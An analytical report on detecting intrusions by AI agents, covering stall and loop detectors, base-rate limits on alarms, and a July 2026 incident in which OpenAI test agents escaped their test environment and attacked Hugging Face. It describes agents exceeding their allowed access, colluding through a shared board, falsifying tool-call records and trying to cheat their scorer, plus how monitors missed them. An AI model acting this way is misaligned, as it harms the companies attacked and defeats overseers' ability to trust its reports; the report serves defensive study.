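| Parallel work | Measured by Lin and colleagues: scans in the background, but no parallel investigation | Measured by Javed and Paxson: 35 campaigns used 9,306 computers | Measured by Lin and colleagues: up to eight sub-agents at once, 2.82 on average |
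| Fatigue | Measured in studies that Ferguson-Walter and colleagues cite: fatigue makes operators less effective | Inferred: none | Inferred: none, though long runs can bring lost records and more loops |

No single row of the table separates people, fixed tools and agents. People also run scanners, so their traffic includes bursts at machine speed. Some of the professionals in the university test started a scan and came back later for the results. Sixteen hours of steady activity would rule out one person typing, but not a fixed tool or a team working in shifts.

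Combining response speed with the ability to handle unexpected errors may work better. A fixed tool is fast but can't respond to an error its programmer didn't expect, while a person can but usually takes longer. If a service returns an unfamiliar error and gets a sensible, newly written response two seconds later, the sender is most likely an agent. This is an inference, and nobody appears to have measured how accurate this rule is on mixed traffic. It would also miss an agent stuck in a loop, because an agent that ignores the error message looks like a script.

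### Identifying an agent from telemetry

Hidden instructions have become less useful since the Palisade experiment. Pasquini and colleagues found them unreliable against recent models such as Claude Opus 5, which also recognise them as a sign of a trap. Their decoy services instead prompt visitors for information that a real service might require, such as the name of the model making the request or a written reason for a change.

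Some agents stalled at these requests in a distinctive way. An agent running Grok 4.6 sent 123 connection requests to one service and gave 69 different versions of its model's name, sending the correct one only once. A person would be unlikely to produce such a series by hand, and a fixed tool would need a list of model names prepared in advance.

The method was about 90% accurate at identifying which model an agent used, but every visitor in the experiment was an agent. Trace, an earlier system that the researchers describe, was also tested only on agents. It identified the model family from an agent's shell commands in 98% of sessions, choosing among seven models in a single type of exercise. Neither figure measures how often a person or an ordinary script would be mistaken for an agent.

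Ordinary telemetry reveals less than these special services do. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on data from more than 625,000 organisations, reports that in many incidents AI assistance is invisible in telemetry. In one case, Sophos could prove that an attacker had used about a dozen agents to develop malware, but only because the attacker had left the development system on a device that Sophos could examine.

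However, "AI assistance" also includes cases where a person asks a chatbot for a script and then runs it, which leaves only the script's activity in the victim's logs. The Sophos finding therefore shows that defenders often can't detect the use of AI, but it doesn't show that an agent choosing each step would be equally hard to recognise.

Sophos also describes malware called LameHug, which requests commands from an online language model while it runs on the victim's computer. Its connection to the model's provider is one of the few reliable signs of it. An agent that runs on the attacker's own machine connects to the provider from there, so the victim never sees the connection.

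### Does it matter who is stuck?

Whether an attacker is a person or an agent may matter very little for raising an alarm. Sophos points out that attackers who use AI still need a way in, move from one computer to another and send stolen data through channels that defenders can watch. A login limit counts failures from people and agents alike, and a defender can lock the account or disconnect the computer before finding out who was responsible.

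This works only if people and agents fail in the same places and for long enough. A threshold based on professionals who persist all day could miss an agent that quits after 20 minutes. Sub-agents that each fail a few times at different services could also stay under every limit, unless the defender counts their failures together.

Telling a human from an agent matters more after an alert. A person stuck on one server has probably stopped investigating the others, which gives the defender some time. A system like ARTEMIS may have one sub-agent stuck on a server while others make progress elsewhere. Sophos warns that AI can shorten an investigation to minutes, while the repair still waits for a maintenance window or a 48-hour deadline. If the intruder is an agent, the defender has more reason to isolate the affected systems first.

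The type of intruder also affects which defences are worth trying. In the Tularosa study, the warning changed what people expected, and those who had both a warning and decoys made the least progress on several measures. That result gives no reason to expect an agent to react the same way. A defender who identifies the model could also work out which company to ask about the attacker's account.

None of these methods shows whether an agent is hostile. The accounts agent with the outdated password would also respond to errors quickly and sensibly, so a supplier that blocked every visitor it identified as an agent would shut out its own customer.

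## What did defenders notice in real intrusions by agents?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had been working on tasks that no model has completed, so the incident shows what stuck agents can do outside a staged experiment. The incident set off alarms at both companies, some of them weeks before anyone stopped the agents.

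### Stuck agents find one another

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each of the test's 898 tasks gives an agent a vulnerability to exploit. The agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. The agents ran in separate environments without direct internet access, but they could all install software from the same internal package store, Artifactory. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. Two models took part in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The research model did most of the damage.

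No model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, about 22% of the total. Some agents turned Artifactory into an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Part of this difference may arise because agents stop once they solve their task, while stuck agents keep running and have longer to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had a higher reasoning effort, which lets a model spend more tokens on a task. ExploitGym had said that some tasks might be impossible, but other unsolved tasks may only be too hard for the models so far.

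Agents had already shown a habit of searching for another route during training. On 8 May, a training task referred to files on Google Drive that the agent could not reach. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through Artifactory. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own.

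OpenAI later searched the models' written reasoning for similar behaviour. In one of the training runs behind the research model, probing outside the task became more frequent as training went on. The models involved in the incident probed most when a tool or internet access was missing or broken. One agent had to set a particular time for a social media post, but its interface had no option for this. It explored its environment, gained administrator rights and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. Such rewards probably taught the model that searching more widely works when the intended route is blocked, which would fit the staged-error experiments described earlier.

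For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators found that the agents who first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

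They had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check its report, so what is known about the alarms comes from the two companies' accounts and from commentators who read them.

Most stuck agents probably never joined the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If it launched at least 20,000 and spread them evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 had an unsolved task. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board were among them, that would be only about a quarter. This estimate is rough because OpenAI may have run some tasks more often than others.

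OpenAI describes the agents' activity at Hugging Face as an attempt to steal solutions, but the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the program that scored their work. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct flags, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents were trying to get past this check, which OpenAI had not built.

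These agents were stalled on their assigned tasks, but they kept making new findings in their search for a way to cheat. A transcript monitor that looked only for lack of progress might have flagged an agent early on, then cleared it once it joined the others and started to learn from them. To catch the agent at that stage, the monitor would also have to check whether its progress was related to the assigned task.

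### The alarms in order

People or software noticed something wrong at least five times before OpenAI stopped the tests.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team at OpenAI | OpenAI does not describe a response |
| 27 June | A port sweep inside the research network | OpenAI's security monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
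| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under heavy use, and an alert followed | OpenAI's monitoring systems and responders | Took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Many weak signals across several systems | Hugging Face's detection system and security team | Cut off the attackers' network access |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Stopped ExploitGym that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next |

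A port sweep tries the same service on many computers, which is the kind of scanning Jung and colleagues' test was designed to catch. On 27 June the alarm worked as intended. The responders correctly concluded that agents in an ExploitGym test were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons, but they may have thought a scan by an ExploitGym agent was part of the exercise, since those agents are supposed to attack things. If so, the explanation should have worried rather than reassured them, because the agents were attacking the wrong systems. The alarm also came too late to be an early warning, since agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the previous evening.

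The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI's report gives two slightly different accounts of how the investigation began. In the main text, a monitoring alert on 5 July prompted it, while in the closing timeline, responders noticed unusual activity as they were restoring the service. The agents had held administrator access for more than a week before responders discovered it. The outage probably helped to expose them, and a smaller or slower group might have kept its access for longer.

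The responders revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found, but OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not realise at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. Staff had identified the board on 27 June, but this information apparently did not reach those leaders.

The next traces were much fainter. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory returned errors, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an attempt succeeded. Three errors would not trigger any reasonable alarm, and a defender counting errors would have had even less to see once the agents got through.

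At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool raised an alert about requests to the services that control accounts and permissions. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's central store, took control of the machine running their environment, and created a new administrator account. One agent solved its assigned challenge at 17:34, so at least some of the activity around this alert came from agents that were making progress.

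The attack on Hugging Face was separate from this and had ended six days earlier. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in that attack by following up an alarm about something else. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

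All three alerts from OpenAI's monitoring systems came from telemetry, even though OpenAI ran the agents and had their transcripts. Until then, it had monitored models' reasoning mainly in coding agents that its staff used, and less in research tests. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, a second tool, which reviews risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined.

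Both tools had an easier job than a live monitor, because OpenAI already knew that these runs contained an attack. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate for either tool. The claim is still plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about cheating. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

But the transcripts were not completely reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the recorded result of a tool call in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. The falsifications the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' preparations for them remained visible in the transcripts.

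### What Hugging Face could see

Like the supplier in the invoice example, Hugging Face had telemetry but no transcripts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise in security telemetry. The system flagged the intrusion by linking several signals, none of which revealed the intruders on its own.

Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed, gives a similar account, published by SANS, a security training organisation. He writes that the early reconnaissance produced uncertain signals, each too weak to meet the threshold for escalation. A defender who waited for one obvious failure would have missed them.

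Two commentaries on Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, disagree about how well the security signals were correlated. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says that several security layers produced signals, but that nothing combined them during the attack and their priority stayed too low. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says that the system did correlate the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. In both accounts, useful evidence existed before anyone acted on it.

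The delay mattered because the attack began on a weekend. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last action that noze reports came almost 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

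Afterwards, Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions, according to the interactive replay it published with the timeline, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The daily figures below come from noze.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a base elsewhere |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking into Hugging Face and moving between its systems |
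| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

Fortune (2026) reports that most of these actions failed, according to Hugging Face. Anzenna, a security company, warns against using their failure rate to set an alarm, because the first 4,914 actions, all those from 9 and 10 July, took place on other companies' systems, where Hugging Face's controls could not have detected them. The published totals don't show how many of the remaining 12,699 actions, from the last three days, failed.

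The failures revealed the attackers but also helped them. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's observation that thousands of failed attempts created enough noise to hide the route that worked. Each failed attempt took the agents very little effort, but the defenders had to decide whether it mattered.

The successful steps could also look more ordinary than the failed ones. According to noze, the attackers used one stolen credential to gain administrator access to several internal clusters at 22:43 UTC on 11 July, because someone had mistakenly given its account too many rights. The credential was valid, so a detector that ranks events by errors would have placed this step near the bottom, although it was among the most damaging of the attack. A defender can infer from repeated failures that an intruder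 is present, but then has to look for successes that follow them.

The agents probably did not create this noise on purpose. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, agents that discussed falsifying records meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Hugging Face, however, mentions having to separate real damage from "decoy activity".

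Even code left behind by accident made the clean-up harder. Lee reports that code from the test was scattered across Hugging Face's systems, and responders could not tell it from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. They therefore rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the attack and says this took hours instead of the usual days.

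The telemetry also gave little indication of why the attack slowed down. Recovered actions fell by about half on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified, had ended at the same moment around the start of that day, but they could not establish why. To Hugging Face, the slowdown could have looked as if the attackers had found what they wanted, given up or become more careful.

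### Stalling, parallel work or plain speed?

Stalling on their original tasks led the agents to attack Hugging Face, but most of the noticeable activity seems to have come from many agents working in parallel. The 7,677 actions on 11 July would average about 11 per agent across 700 agents. The real distribution was surely uneven, and many agents may have worked on the attack without touching Hugging Face's systems. But a large group can produce thousands of events even if no single agent is especially active.

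The 17,613 actions fell into about 6,280 clusters, fewer than three per cluster on average, which also suggests that the agents were not stuck in long loops. If Hugging Face grouped similar actions together, long loops of identical requests would have produced fewer, larger clusters. Willison (2026) quotes the timeline on how many paths the attackers could test and how quickly they could replace a failed one. An agent in a fixation tests few paths and is slow to replace one that fails.

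The timing also doesn't fit stalling, because the busiest day was one of rapid progress. Hugging Face recovered the fewest actions per full day on 10 July, when the agents were still looking for a way in. The number rose almost sevenfold on 11 July, after one agent found it. According to Wijk and colleagues, another agent reproduced the discovery and posted it on the board, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to follow it up. Of 533 agents that had already been active on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% soon joined the attack. Some of the difference between the two days may come from the records, since Hugging Face could probably recover more of what happened on its own systems than elsewhere.

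Some failures were also deliberate experiments. Agents with little budget left volunteered to try things that might wreck their own tasks, such as shutting down the program they were meant to attack, so that others could learn from the result. Such an attempt could end the agent's run but still teach the group something new, so a monitor that followed each agent separately would have counted a failure where the group was making progress.

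Splitting the work this way also makes failure limits on each source less effective. Hugging Face reports that the actions came from a swarm of short-lived environments, so a rule that allowed each one a few failures might never have been triggered. Javed and Paxson's method, which pools failures across sources, might work better against such an attack.

OpenAI's alarms had other causes. The port sweep of 27 June was out-of-scope probing. Stalled tasks may have prompted it, but the agents already had administrator access, and OpenAI does not connect the sweep with any particular task. Sustained activity by many agents caused the outage of 4 July. OpenAI does not report how much of that activity failed, so loops may have contributed. The calls that raised the alarm on 19 July were unusual, but OpenAI does not describe them as failures, and the agents were rapidly gaining access at the time.

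The agents' attack with a RubyGem, a package of Ruby code, was much less noticeable. On 13 July, they used one to take control of OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory. They had a working attack by 03:06 UTC, waited for a signal from other agents, and ran it at 08:46. Half an hour later, they used their new administrator rights to list Artifactory's users, groups and permissions. OpenAI reports no alert about any of this at the time. Its next alert came six days later and concerned other activity. The preparation may well have included failed attempts, but by the time the agents acted they were neither stalled nor in a hurry, so an alarm based on repeated failure would have had little to detect.

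Elastic, which sells security software, argues that familiar detection rules could have caught much of the Hugging Face intrusion. It matched the stages of the attack with rules it already offers, which look for behaviour such as running unexpected code, collecting credentials and moving from one system to another. These rules detect what an intruder achieves, so they don't depend on the intruder getting stuck. But Elastic did this after the whole attack had been laid out, and Hugging Face had more trouble getting someone to act on signals in time than getting the signals.

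Elastic also recorded a clear case of speed in an intrusion involving the attack tool CyberStrikeAI. The intruder made 56 calls to cloud services in 141 milliseconds, about one every 2.5 milliseconds. Test agents in the Palisade experiment took up to 1.7 seconds to answer a message, so a language model could hardly have read the result of each call before choosing the next. A script or several parallel processes must have sent the calls, perhaps after a single decision by the model.

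A burst like this can stand out even if every call succeeds, so a defender does not have to wait for the intruder to fail. But it is weak evidence of an agent, because ordinary cloud management scripts send bursts too. The defender would have to check whether the account normally makes such calls, and normally makes them all at once.

| Case | Most likely source of the noise | Would a count of repeated failures have helped? |
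|---|---|---|
| Port sweep, 27 June | Out-of-scope probing | Probably, but staff already had an alert and let the test continue |
| Artifactory outage, 4 July | Parallel work | Unclear, since OpenAI does not say how many requests failed |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Parallel work, set off by stalled tasks | Perhaps, if pooled across sources and systems |
| RubyGem attack, 13 July | Little noise reported | Probably not |
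| Identity-related calls, 19 July | Agents gaining and using new access | Probably not |
| CyberStrikeAI | Plain speed | Not needed, since the timing alone was unusual |

### The cases nobody noticed

These cases are a poor guide to how often defenders notice an agent. An intrusion becomes a case study only after somebody discovers it, and noisy intrusions are easier to discover. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents carry out 100 intrusions, 20 noisy and 80 quiet, and that defenders notice half of the noisy ones and 5% of the quiet ones. Defenders would then know of ten noisy intrusions and four quiet ones, so about 71% of known cases would be noisy, compared with 20% of all intrusions. Any set of cases found through alarms will over-represent noisy intrusions in the same way.

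Some activity in the OpenAI incident went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI's investigation found that an agent first wrote an unexpected file to Artifactory on 20 April, 68 days before the port-sweep alert. The first request on a message board dates from 12 May. Investigators know about these events only because later, more noticeable ones led them to search the old records.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes almost a million web links that the agents created, mostly through a public link shortener, to store and pass on pieces of code. The outside researchers decoded more than 80,000 blocks of code from these links. Hugging Face knew that the attackers had used link shorteners, and it recognised the code as copies of material it already had, but it did not know about this collection until the researchers reported it on 21 September.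 The links had stayed online for more than two months. Investigators can miss even a very large volume of activity on a service they are not watching.

Three of the researchers learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their startup's product, Parse, in June. While looking into that, they came across a scan of a dozen suspicious links and investigated further. An earlier report on a website called Collusion.wiki had shown that OpenAI's agents were using several outside websites to share answers to their tests. The owner of such a site could easily have overlooked a few strange requests in June, and would have struggled to explain them.

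Published cases probably also leave out many failures. An agent that guesses passwords for ten minutes and then quits causes no damage, so its target has little reason to investigate and even less to publish. Stalling is most likely to be the only visible sign in intrusions like these. The known cases are therefore weighted towards agents that overcame their obstacles, and they can't show how many stalled intruders defenders caught or missed.

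A fairer estimate would have to start from all of an operator's runs, including those that never set off an alarm. OpenAI could make one, because it has searched millions of runs for misconduct since the incident and could compare the stalled runs it finds with the network alerts from the same hours. The rates it has published so far cover behaviour such as probing and unauthorised messages between agents, but don't show how much of that behaviour its network monitoring detected.

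## How reliable is a stall alarm when harmless agents stall too?

OpenAI and other operators can search their own runs for stalls because they hold the transcripts, and several harnesses now include a stall detector. A detector that is good at finding stuck agents can still be almost useless for finding attackers, because harmless agents also get stuck and far outnumber malicious ones.

### What stall detectors need to see

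The simplest detectors count identical tool calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formal version. The harness reduces each call to a hash, here a short fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments, and reports a loop if the same fingerprint appears twice within W steps:

hash(actionᵢ) = hash(actionⱼ) and j − i ≤ W, for some i < j

Taken literally, this rule would flag a programming agent that runs its tests, fixes a bug and runs the same tests again. Working detectors therefore wait for more repeats, and often require the same result each time. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* lists the current rules in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The detector is on by default, can halt the run, and reports an agent as stuck after any of the following:

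- the same action with the same result four times
- the same action ending in an error three times
- three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress
- two actions that alternate, with unchanged results, for six cycles
- repeated errors caused by a full context

The rule on alternating actions covers loops that the joint testing exercise's check for three identical calls in a row would miss.

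The open-source agent OpenClaw waits longer. According to its *Tool-loop detection* documentation, it keeps the last 30 tool calls, warns at 10 repeats and blocks at 20 if the results are also identical. This detector is off by default, and the documentation says that flagship models rarely need it. A second check, which is on by default, watches the next three calls after the harness has condensed a context that has grown too long, and stops the run if all three are the same and return the same result. The *DeLoop* experiments found about twice as many looping runs when the agent worked from summaries, which supports checking at that point.

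OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* describes a more careful way of counting repeats. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, counts a repeat only if the model has seen the result of a call and then makes the same call again. Five identical calls in a single turn therefore count as one. Using another tool in between does not reset the count, but changing the inputs does, so the default rule misses fixations in which the inputs vary. Developers can reduce this problem by specifying which inputs matter, so that a new timestamp doesn't make every call look different.

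Even exact repetition can be harmless. An agent waiting for a long job to finish may check the job's status many times. This is called polling, and OpenClaw has a separate rule for it. Some retries are also reasonable, such as those after a 503 error (service unavailable). JetBrains' *What Is an AI Agent Loop?* contrasts such retries with sending the same faulty request 20 times.

Detectors that compare successive pieces of reasoning have a different weakness, because they can flag similar reasoning as a loop even when the agent's actions differ. Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported false alarms when a model wrote similar reasoning before each of several different tool calls. According to a reply on Cursor's support forum, false loop alarms are a known issue, especially when the agent uses a browser.

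A language model that reviews the transcript can, in principle, judge whether repetition makes sense if it is told what the agent is supposed to be doing. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, the reviewing model was flagging legitimate batch work, such as adding a header to many files. The developer SandyTao520 (2026) explains in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* that the model was given only the recent turns, without the user's request, and was not instructed to compare the arguments of the calls, so edits to different files looked like the same edit repeated.

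The fix gave the reviewer the original request and told it to compare file names, line numbers and content. It also moved the first review from turn 30 to turn 40 and lengthened the default interval between reviews from 3 turns to 10. The longer interval should reduce false alarms, but a real loop can now run longer before anything stops it.

| Detector | What it needs to see | Harmless work that can set it off |
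|---|---|---|
| Count of identical calls | Tool names, arguments and preferably results | Polling a job that has not finished |
| Similarity of successive reasoning | The agent's written reasoning | Different actions introduced in similar words |
| Falling variety of actions | The model's probabilities, or a long record of its actions | Focused work after a period of exploration |
| Reviewing model | The transcript and the user's request | The same edit in many files |

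All four need information from the operator's side, so the owner of a target can at best count repeated or failed requests.

### Can a detector warn before the loop starts?

By the time an agent has repeated an action four times, it is already stuck. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, look for an earlier sign in the variety of actions the model is considering. They measure this with entropy. If the model would choose action i with probability pᵢ, the entropy of its choice, in bits, is

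H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose an agent is equally likely to run any of four commands. The entropy of its choice is 2 bits. Fifty turns later, it has a 97% chance of running one command and a 1% chance of running each of the others, and the entropy has fallen to about 0.24 bits. The entropy would be zero if the agent were certain to run one particular command.

Duan and colleagues calculate the entropy from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens it writes. They then use a Mann–Whitney U test to compare a window of recent values with a baseline from behaviour without loops. The test compares each value in one group with each value in the other and counts how often the first is larger. It uses only the order of the values, so a few extreme ones can't dominate the result.

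In an invented example, the recent entropies are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and the baseline entropies are 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. The recent value is lower in 15 of the 16 possible pairs. If both groups came from the same distribution, it would be lower in eight pairs on average. All 70 ways of dividing the eight ranked values into two groups of four would then be equally likely, and only two of them make the recent value lower in at least 15 pairs. The probability of such a result by chance is therefore 2/70, or about 3%.

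That would be too weak for an alarm that the harness checks throughout a run. With 20 independent comparisons at this level, a harmless agent would have about a 44% chance of at least one false alarm. Real comparisons would also overlap, and an agent's consecutive choices depend on one another, so the nominal 3% could itself be wrong. An operator would have to set the threshold by testing the detector on complete runs that never looped.

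The reported lead time is long. Duan and colleagues found that the distribution of actions drifted away from normal tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began, and they describe the resulting warning as reliable. They also tried to prevent loops by making the model's choices more random or by summarising its history:

| Model | Runs that looped, no intervention | With adjusted randomness | With summaries |
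|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

About 60% to 92% of the loops therefore remained, so an early warning is of limited use if the operator has no dependable remedy. These figures don't measure the detector's accuracy, because an intervention can fail after a correct warning.

Entropy can also be low because the agent knows what to do next. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) divided runs from ten datasets into early, middle and late phases and found that in eight datasets the agents' behaviour varied less at the end than at the start. In Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks, entropy fell from 1.46 to 0.43. In the other two datasets it rose, possibly because agents tried new things after failing. Duan and colleagues used a different measurement, but these results suggest that a detector should compare an agent with normal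 runs at the same stage, not with its own first few turns.

Studies on predicting failures of any kind give less reason for optimism about early warnings. They usually report an AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Counting pairs as in the Mann–Whitney test gives the invented example above an AUROC of 15/16, or 0.94. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, AUROCs ranged from 0.349 to 0.731 across the datasets with known outcomes.

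A detector may score well partly by recognising hard tasks. If it rates every run of a difficult task as likely to fail, it will catch many failures, but it can't distinguish the attempts that are going wrong from the others. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) removed this advantage by comparing runs of the same task. After one step, the detectors scored about 0.49 to 0.52. Training a detector specifically for these comparisons raised its score to only 0.547 after five turns. In one dataset, a detector using features of the agent's behaviour scored 0.656, but only when it had the complete run.

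*Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern in research tasks. When an agent had finished, its stated confidence separated failures from successes well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure of uncertainty averaged above 0.60. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their doubts about the first did little to predict the final result.

This is compatible with the long lead time that Duan and colleagues report, because a loop is a narrower event than a failure and may have clearer warning signs. But operators can't yet rely on such signals to tell early whether a run will fail. FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that does stop failing runs effectively, suppresses alarms for the first 20 steps and also uses test results as a sign of progress.

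### One day of alarms

Suppose a defender has a perfect stall detector, which flags every session with a stall and no others. In this invented example, the defender sees 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are hostile. Stalls occur in 60% of the hostile sessions and 12% of the harmless ones.

| | Hostile | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall, so an alarm | 6 | 11,999 | 12,005 |
| No stall, so no alarm | 4 | 87,991 | 87,995 |
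| All sessions | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The detector raises about 12,005 alarms, and six of them concern hostile sessions. Precision is about 0.05%, or one alarm in 2,000. The formula behind this is Bayes' theorem, with I for an intrusion and A for an alarm, as before:

Pr(I | A) = Pr(I) Pr(A | I) / [Pr(I) Pr(A | I) + Pr(¬I) Pr(A | ¬I)]

Before the alarm, the odds that a session is hostile are 10 to 99,990, or about 1 to 10,000. The likelihood ratio of a stall is 60% divided by 12%, which is 5, so a stall raises the odds to about 1 to 2,000. For an alarm to be as likely right as wrong, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 10,000. If 60% of hostile sessions still stalled, harmless agents could stall in only about one session in 16,700.

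Even with better agents, most alarms would be false. If the share of harmless sessions that stall fell from 12% to 1%, and hostile agents stalled as often as before, defenders would still get about 1,000 false alarms a day and six true ones.

Axelsson (2000) first worked this argument out in detail for network defence in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The example is a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusive record and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

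Axelsson concludes that the false-positive rate, not the ability to recognise attacks, limits an intrusion detection system. This rate can be much higher when counted per session than per event. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000 and a harmless session contains 100 independent events, about 9.5% of harmless sessions will produce at least one alarm.

The lack of an alarm can also mislead. In the invented day, only one in about 22,000 sessions without an alarm is hostile, but that rate is low mainly because hostile sessions are rare. The detector misses four of the ten hostile sessions.

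### A second sign

Combining signs can raise precision considerably. Suppose the defender also checks for a second sign that appears in 50% of hostile sessions but only 0.25% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 200. If this sign is independent of stalling, the ratios multiply to 1,000. About three hostile and 30 harmless sessions have both signs, so precision rises to about 9%, but the defender now misses seven of the ten hostile sessions.

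The base rate still has a large effect:

| Hostile share of sessions | Precision of a stall alone | Precision with an independent second sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.8% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 99% |

Warning signs are seldom independent, because one obstacle often causes several of them. An agent with an outdated password produces failed logins, then perhaps a locked account, then requests to other services as it tries to do its job another way. A defender who treats these as three separate pieces of evidence counts the same problem three times.

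For signs A and B that depend on each other, the correct combined ratio is

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × Pr(B | A, I) / Pr(B | A, ¬I)

The defender has to measure the second factor in sessions that already show the first sign. In the worst case for the example, the second sign occurs only in sessions that have stalled, whether hostile or harmless, so the stall adds no information once the defender has seen the second sign. Five hostile and about 250 harmless sessions then show both signs. The combined likelihood ratio is 200 instead of 1,000, and precision is about 2% instead of 9%.

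The most useful second sign would therefore be one that an ordinary obstacle is unlikely to cause. A refused request is a poor choice because it may well be the obstacle itself. A login from a country where the customer has no staff is more promising, because a wrong password doesn't change where an agent connects from.

### Harmless agents in real alerts

No published field data give the likelihood ratio of a stall, but security companies do report how often harmless agents set off alarms meant for attackers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes a near-textbook case of fixation. In June 2026, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the programming language Python from its official website using a Windows utility that attackers also use, and Sophos' software blocked it. One second later, the agent tried again with a different output location. About ten minutes after that, it tried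 several more variations and then another utility that attackers use, and the software blocked all of these attempts.

The task was harmless, but an attacker who had just broken into the computer could have left much the same record. Sophos says this kind of switching once distinguished an active adversary from a simple script, and that harmless agents now do it routinely. Changing tools after a failure is therefore weaker evidence of an attack than it used to be, even though it is a sign that an agent is trying to escape a stall.

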